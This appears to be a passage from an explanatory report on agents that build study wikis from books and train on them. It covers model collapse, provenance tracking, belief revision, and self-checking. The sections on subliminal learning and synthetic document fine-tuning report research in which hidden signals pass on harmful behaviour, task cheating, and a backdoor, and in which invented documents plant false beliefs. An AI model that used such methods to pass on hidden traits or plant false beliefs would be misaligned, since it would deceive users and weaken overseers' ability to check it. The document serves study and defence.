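
The variance shrinks because each model measures the spread around the mean of its own sample, and a sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 heights per round, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The later models produce almost no very large or very small heights.

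Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by M − 1. The expected variance then stays constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance in each run still goes to zero. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a percentage rise doesn't make up for an equal percentage fall. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in most runs shrinks. With 100 heights per round, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it.

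Suresh and colleagues stress that this is slow, since the number of rounds it takes grows with the number of samples. They calculated how long words last when each model learns word frequencies from the previous model's text. By their formula, a word that occurred once in the original has about a 16% chance of still appearing after ten rounds, while one that occurred 20 times has about a 97% chance. Rare facts, which people are most likely to need notes for, would disappear first.

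### From inevitable collapse to bounded error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original text less well and wrote sentences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

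Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people rarely throw away old data. They trained series of small models on children's stories. Errors increased every round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed original, not from human authorship.

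They also proved, for a simple linear model, that error grows without limit if new data replaces old, but stays bounded if data accumulates. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the newest batch is an ever smaller share of the total, and the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. After 100 rounds, replacement therefore gives 100 times the first model's error, while accumulation gives less than 1.65 times. If each round instead generates a bigger dataset without keeping the original, the error after 100 rounds is about 5 times the first model's and keeps growing.

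Later work has mostly supported the reply. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises proofs for many types of model and concludes that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data. Part of the remaining dispute is about the definition of collapse. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers define it differently, so the same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In Gerstgrasser's test with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the increase in errors, but the generated faces no longer had glasses. The model avoided collapse if the term means runaway error, but not if it includes the loss of rare details.

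### Whether this applies to an agent that keeps its books

The collapse argument depends on each model learning from text the previous model generated on its own. An agent writing study material has the book in its context, so the material can contain facts missing from the agent's weights. The argument fits better if the agent summarises a famous book from memory, or trains on its saved answers instead of notes.

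Collapse also requires the generated text to replace the original. The agent still has its books, but they don't protect a model that trains only on the notes. In these experiments, including original text in the training data every round protected the model. The owner could do the same with the books, and could also have the agent write new study material from them each time. The books can't protect what the model knew before, and few owners have the original training data that could. Lin and colleagues substituted public web text, which made up 10% of the training mix in their smaller experiments.

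Errors can pass from one model to the next if the agent fine-tunes its model, uses that model to write the next set of notes, and then fine-tunes it again. The owner can prevent this by always going back to the original model and training it once on everything in the library, although this takes more computing as the library grows.

Random losses need many rounds of training to do much damage, and an owner who retrains every month completes only 12 a year. A consistent bias is more dangerous. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, and models that summarise research are biased because they tend to drop the same kinds of qualification. Accumulating versions of a note doesn't help if they all omit the same detail, such as the dose.

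An agent that trains from its books is therefore unlikely to suffer model collapse in the strict sense. It is more likely to forget earlier material, or to learn the mistakes in its notes along with the facts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also learn something from its training text that no reader would find there. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

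More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers on other subjects, then had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. The student's rate was then about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

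The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly alters the numbers it picks. Training the student to reproduce those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models. It also disappeared when a model only read the numbers in its context, so a wiki that no model is trained on shouldn't pass on traits this way.

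A model that trains on its own notes automatically meets the condition of shared weights. If it hasn't changed since it wrote them, it already has whatever traits they carry. The risk comes from notes written by a version of the model with different traits, such as a copy with an earlier faulty fine-tuning or one instructed to adopt a persona. Training on those notes could pass on the traits even if a person had checked every sentence and found it faithful to the source.

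Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in two small open models it was strong only at certain adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with the instructions from its training and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new kinds of training task it tried, and describes a method for detecting and preventing it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that more complex traits can pass on, including a tendency to cheat on tasks and a backdoor (behaviour set off by a particular trigger), but it also found the effect sensitive to the setup.

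Calling the effect an artifact is somewhat too strong, because Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small image classifier that didn't use LoRA. Even if the effect were an artifact, that would be little reassurance here, because SEAL, SCoL and Microfitting all use LoRA, and an agent may well have the same opening instructions in training and in use.

### False facts from invented documents

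Training can also make a model accept a false claim that the training text states openly. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers choose such a claim, have one model write news articles, textbook passages and commentary that treat it as true, and train another model on those documents.

Training on fake documents can change a model's beliefs even when the model can recognise the documents as fake. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated such documents on most subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that began with a warning saying so. The model still changed its beliefs after training on them. An agent that can spot a dubious source while reading therefore has to reject it before training.

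Beliefs acquired this way are also harder to change through argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. The prompt-trained model accepted those facts more fully than an ordinary model did, but gave them up more easily than the 25 models did when a user challenged it over several turns. This persistence could be useful if the trained-in fact corrects outdated information, but if the fact is wrong, a user's objection or a corrected wiki page may not be enough to change the model's answer.

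Active Reading is roughly similar to this procedure for teaching a model a false fact, since both produce many varied texts that treat the same claims as true. An owner who turned a bad medical book into study material would unintentionally repeat the experiment, and the variety that helps a model learn true facts would also help it learn the book's false ones.

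## How stored claims are traced, checked and withdrawn

Suppose an agent reads a new book about running databases and uses it to write or change ten pages of a wiki. Three months later, the owner learns that the author invented many of the test results. The agent can delete its summary of the book, but the book's claims also appear on pages about backups, storage and security, mixed with claims from manuals and talks. To remove them without losing the rest, the agent needs a record of which source each claim came from, which most wikis don't keep.

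### What the agent needs to have recorded

These four claims might all appear in the agent's notes on backups:

| Claim | Support for it | After the agent withdraws the book |
|---|---|---|
| A restart during a backup damages the files in version 12 | Page 88 of the book, and separately the official manual | Stays, citing only the manual |
| Compression doubles the time a backup takes | Page 91 of the book | Goes |
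| Compressed backups should run at night | The compression claim, together with the company's traffic figures | Goes, although it never cites the book |
| Backups slow the database down for other users | A 2023 talk, which the agent set aside because the book contradicted it | Returns |

A search for the book's title would find only the first two claims. The agent can keep the first claim only if it recorded the manual as a second source and the manual is independent of the book. An agent that skips a fact because the page already has it would not record the manual, and would later delete a true claim. To find the third claim, the agent needs a link to it from the claim it came from. It can restore the fourth only if it kept that claim after setting it aside.

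*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows such links. It first takes everything that depends on a bad source out of use, so the agent can't rely on a doubtful note in the meantime. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and returns an item to use only if it passes a set of checks. The researchers tested the system on stored preferences, tool outputs and procedures from past tasks, not on notes about books. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use, while MEMOREPAIR left none. Its design guarantees this result if the agent has recorded every link.

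The system never restored many of the withdrawn items. After the researchers corrected a source, it restored 45% of the items it might have rebuilt in one collection and 33% in the other. After they deleted a source, it restored 22% and 5%, respectively. Trying to rebuild everything raised these shares by less than four percentage points.

Missing links did a lot of damage. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These results roughly fit a simple formula:

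share still in use = 1 − (1 − share of links missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of links the system must follow to reach an item, and a value of about 19 fits the results. Most wiki pages are only one or two links from a source. For pages two links away, losing 1% of the links would leave about 2% of the affected items in use, and losing 10% would leave 19%.

Following links can't correct every effect of a bad claim. *MemTX* (2026), a similar system, can't repair a note whose origin nobody recorded, and it can only log an action that the agent can't undo, such as a refund that has already gone through. In one of Zhao's tests, repairing the stored items hardly changed what an adapter trained on them had learned. Training the adapter to forget the material worked much better, but 83% of later actions still used outdated information from the stored items. Only combining the two methods dealt with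 both the adapter and the stored items.

### Truth maintenance and belief revision

The truth maintenance systems that Jon Doyle developed in 1979 do this by storing every belief with its reasons. A belief is "in" while at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. A reason can also depend on something being absent. For example, the reason for the claim from the 2023 talk would be that the speaker made it and no better source contradicts it. When the contradicting book goes out, that reason holds again and the claim comes back in. Two beliefs can't keep each other in without outside support, so two wiki pages that cite only each other would both go out.

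The other theory concerns which beliefs should change, whatever the method of storing them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. An agent's beliefs form a set K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines three operations on it:

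- **Expansion**, K + p, adds the claim p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two:

K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

Withdrawing the database book is a series of contractions, while accepting a new edition that reverses an old recommendation is a revision.

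AGM's Recovery rule gives the wrong result when a book turns out to be unreliable. Under this rule, if an agent gives up a belief and later accepts it again, everything it lost along with that belief returns. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source states that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. Philosophers can avoid this problem by starting from a belief base, which lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently. The agent then drops any derived belief that loses its support, as in Doyle's systems.

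Neither theory is easy to apply to a large collection. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of beliefs grows. AGM also needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, but offers little guidance on where to get one. Standard AGM always accepts the newest claim, which is a poor rule for an agent that has just read an unreliable book. Later versions let the agent reject claims that aren't credible enough.

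Ordinary notes lack what both theories need. If a paragraph ends with two citations, the reader can't tell whether each source supports the paragraph on its own or both are needed. One sentence may also contain three claims from different sources. Conventional software can't work out what follows from a paragraph of prose, or reliably recognise that two differently worded paragraphs conflict. A language model can make these judgements, but it makes mistakes, so the theories' guarantees no longer hold.

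### Citations, hashes and lint

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, comes with instructions for keeping a wiki like Karpathy's. On pages that draw on three or more sources, the agent ends a paragraph with the file name of its source. Every page lists its sources at the top. It can also carry a confidence rating of high, medium or low, and a "contested" label if it has unresolved contradictions. For each raw source, the agent stores a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes whenever the text does.

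With these records, the owner of the database wiki could search for the book's file name to find the pages that cite it. The log also lists every file that the agent created or updated for each source. But the instructions include no procedure for withdrawing a source. The markers give a file name but no page number, so checking one paragraph may mean searching the whole book. The hash can't be used to identify a bad book, because it only detects changes to the text.

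The instructions also include a long list of lint checks, in which the agent looks for broken links, pages that no other page links to, altered raw files, contradictions, and pages more than 90 days older than the newest source on the same subject. A script can reliably find broken links and altered files, but finding contradictions requires a model's judgement.

Even an accurate citation can lead to an outdated source. In an experiment from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherited a note summarising a claim in a record from day 31. A record from day 68 withdrew the claim, but the note still cited the earlier record. The agent had six notes and could check only some of them before deciding on day 79. Models frequently relied on the outdated note without checking it, although rules for choosing which notes to check helped. Few memory formats are designed for this problem.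 *MemShift* (2026) examines three formats for moving an agent's memory between programs. All three record where a memory came from, but only one can record the version of the source document, and it has no rule for handling changes to that document.

A system can also stop an update until a person resolves a conflict, as a user called hmbseaotter describes in a comment under Karpathy's file. When a source arrives in hmbseaotter's system, the model compares its claims with the 8 to 15 pages it affects and labels any contradiction as soft, hard or a mismatch of scope. Soft contradictions and mismatches of scope stay in the wiki with an explanation. A hard contradiction stops the ingestion and alerts the user, who must resolve it by hand and record how. A script, which uses no tokens, searches every page for the label of an unresolved contradiction and blocks the update if it finds one.

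A wiki of 300 pages has 44,850 pairs of pages, too many to check routinely. The user therefore has the model check only recently changed pages and those linked to them, and occasionally runs a full check. A contradiction between two old pages can go unnoticed until the next full check. The script also depends on the model to notice and label contradictions. The database book might pass, because nothing in the wiki contradicts a claim that no other source discusses.

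### The Error Book

*Retrieval as Reasoning* adds a record of the agent's own mistakes. Its system, LLM-Wiki, comes from Tencent's WeChat and keeps a file called the Error Book:

1. After each batch of sources, scripts look for structural errors such as broken links, and a model compares the new pages with their sources and with one another.
2. The system records the cause of each error, for example that the model generalised too far from a passage.
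3. It turns the cause into a rule, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index.
4. It adds the open rules to the instructions for writing later pages.
5. It rechecks the faulty pages from time to time and closes an entry once the error has gone.

Scripts also repair structural errors after every batch, while a model periodically repairs unsupported claims and contradictions.

The researchers tested the system on outside documents, using 500 questions from each of three sets that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 1:

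| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Wiki | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.911 |
| Without the Error Book | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| Chunks of the sources instead of wiki pages | 0.778 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| One search, without following links | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.789 |
| LightRAG, the best competing system | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.847 |

The Error Book added between 3.4 and 4.0 points out of 100. On HotpotQA, the system would have lost to LightRAG without it.

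It is less clear that the Error Book made the pages more accurate. Broken links made up 29% to 64% of the errors it detected, depending on the collection, and badly formed references another 19% to 29%. Fixing links helps an agent that finds answers by following them, whether or not the pages are accurate. The comparison removed the whole Error Book, so it can't separate the effect of correcting facts from the effect of repairing links.

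### SOMEM and the value of keeping the sources

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on preserving the evidence. In its system, SOMEM, the agent can regroup and rewrite its notes but can't change the original records. Each statement has a footnote with its date and supporting records. Before accepting an edit, software checks that the originals are intact and that every reference points to something that exists. If a check fails, the system keeps the previous version.

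The sources in these experiments were long conversations, not books. SOMEM had the best overall score on three sets of questions, ahead of the next best method by 2.0 to 3.1 points. The researchers then limited what the model could open when it answered 1,540 questions from one set, LoCoMo:

| What the model could open | Single facts | Several facts combined | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and original records | 94.5% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
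| Original records only | 92.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Notes only | 83.4% | 83.0% | 80.3% |

Losing the originals did about three times as much harm overall as losing the notes. The notes were enough for combining facts, while the originals mattered most for single facts, which fits Cochran's results with research papers. The test may make notes look less useful than they could be, since an agent that knew it would lose the originals might have written fuller notes.

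SOMEM's checks confirm that a footnote leads to a real record, but not that the record supports the statement. The question sets don't test withdrawal. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that two of the three, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, don't check whether the evidence a model receives is current, trusted and still in the store.

SOMEM also scored only 78% on LongMemEval's questions about facts that had changed, compared with 91% and 92% for two systems that store compact records and 92% for a model that read the whole history. SOMEM reached 91% with a different model, so keeping old records doesn't make these errors unavoidable, but the model has to identify which record is current.

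### Keeping everything and staying current

*Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives an everyday example of an outdated memory. A week after Bronsdon had cleared a supplier's approval, his agent told him it was still pending. The newsletter's sponsor sells agent memory, but the newsletter also cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on storing and retrieving memories than on correcting or discarding them.

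An outdated memory can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with tasks in which a hidden rule determined the right tool, and then reversed the rule. After the reversal, a system that only added records succeeded in 21% of the tasks, while one without a memory succeeded in 31%. Their system, TEPA, which archives a record once enough recent results contradict it, succeeded in 95%.

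Simple programs with fixed rules carried out these tasks, so the figures don't predict how a language model would handle old and new notes. The researchers also tested a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 300 questions about updated facts. It answered 58% correctly when the memory kept every version of a fact active, and 89% either with TEPA or when the newest version replaced the older ones. When questions required linking several facts, TEPA's score fell to 4%.

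The paper also gives a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

chance of retrieving an outdated claim × chance of following it > benefit of the notes that are still correct

If an outdated claim comes up in 30% of questions and the agent follows it 80% of the time, it causes errors in 24% of answers. The remaining notes would have to improve accuracy by at least 24 percentage points to offset those errors.

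An agent can keep an old claim without using it. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), each replaced fact points to its successor, and the original observation stays in the history. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) records the date a fact stopped being valid. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that two similar systems answered 120 and 121 of 123 questions about updated facts. Systems that threw away the original records could no longer answer questions about the past.

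The difficult step is deciding which stored claims a new one replaces. *Ground Truth First* describes a system that kept a single entry for a person's state of health, so a record of a passing cold replaced the record of a permanent allergy. *TASK Memory* (2026) found that one crude rule wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection about a single subject. Books on one topic would cause the same problem, because two different notes on backups, for example, may both be true. Products can also lack the protection users expect. According to *StaleBench* (2026), one widely cited update mechanism is missing from the default installation, and a simple add-on that uses no model raised the scores of two releases by 18 and 37 points.

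A newest-first rule is risky for notes on books. The database book was newer than the 2023 talk it displaced. If the agent can't settle a disagreement, it can record both claims and mark the conflict as unresolved, as *MoM* (2026) proposes. Overwriting either claim would make a mistake impossible to reverse.

### Whether a model can check its own notes

The main objection to these checks is that the same model may write a note and check it. If it misread a passage the first time, it may misread it again. If it learned a falsehood in training, a note that repeats the falsehood will look correct to the model.

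How many errors survive checking depends on how many the writer and the checker share. Suppose 10% of the claims in a wiki are wrong and a checker catches 80% of them. That leaves 2% of the claims wrong. If the checker misses half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes as the writer, and catches 80% of the rest, 6% of the claims stay wrong.

Self-checking works on some narrow tasks. In *TASK Memory*, Qwen3-8B judged whether a new fact replaced an old one in its own memory. With text notes alone, it then answered 79% of questions about revised facts correctly, compared with 33% when replaced facts weren't marked and 86% with perfect information about replacements. Marking old facts lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 70% to 59%, but perfect information lowered it by the same amount, so poor self-checking wasn't the cause.

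Models do worse when the same task requires them to notice that a memory is outdated and act on that knowledge. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* (2026) reports a 400-scenario test in which the best model scored 55.2%. Models often recognised that a memory was out of date and used it anyway. They also tended to accept outdated facts assumed in the user's question. Liu and colleagues found only a small benefit in a different task, checking a draft against its source.

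A second model can catch some errors that the first one misses. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, GPT-4o-mini graded another model's answers, and its grades matched those of human reviewers for 90% of 240 answers. But GPT-4o-mini had a list of the correct claims, which the owner of a wiki doesn't have. Checking a wiki is more like Cochran's study, where GPT-5.4 had only the cited passages and agreed with people much less often.

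Different models share some weaknesses. All 22 versions that Zahraei and colleagues tested were less faithful to claims they disagreed with, so a second model might approve the first one's unjustified "correction". *MEMOIR* (2026) has several models vote before it retires a fact, and keeps the retired fact so that the decision can be reversed. Voting helps only if the models don't all make the same mistake, and the method still needs a large-scale test.

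The objection is therefore strong for errors of meaning, such as a lost qualification or a false cause. It doesn't apply to broken links, missing citations and altered files, which a script can find without a model. None of these studies had the same notes checked by their writer, a second model and a person, so how the three compare is still unknown.

### What human review costs

People seem to be more consistent at this work, since Cochran's two reviewers agreed with each other far more often than GPT-5.4 agreed with them. But people's time is limited, and the time a review takes depends heavily on how precise the citations are. Suppose a new source changes 12 pages and adds five claims to each. If a reviewer needs one minute to open the cited passage and compare it with the claim, checking all 60 claims takes an hour. If the citations name only a 400-page book and each check takes five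 minutes, the same review takes five hours. For 100 such sources, the totals are 100 hours and 500 hours. These times are assumptions, but they show why it is worth having the agent record page numbers and timestamps from the start.

Few owners will spend even 100 hours checking a wiki. Checking 20 random claims takes about 20 minutes and is a good way to find out whether the wiki has a serious problem. If 10% of its claims are wrong, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong claim. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, so a clean sample doesn't mean the wiki is free of errors.

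A reviewer can get more from the same time by starting with claims that many other notes depend on and claims that would be dangerous if wrong. In the database wiki, that means checking the advice about restarts before a remark about the software's history. The owner can also test the records before a source turns out to be bad, by picking a book and asking the agent to list everything that depends on it. Searching the wiki for a few names or figures that appear only in that book will then reveal some of what the list missed.
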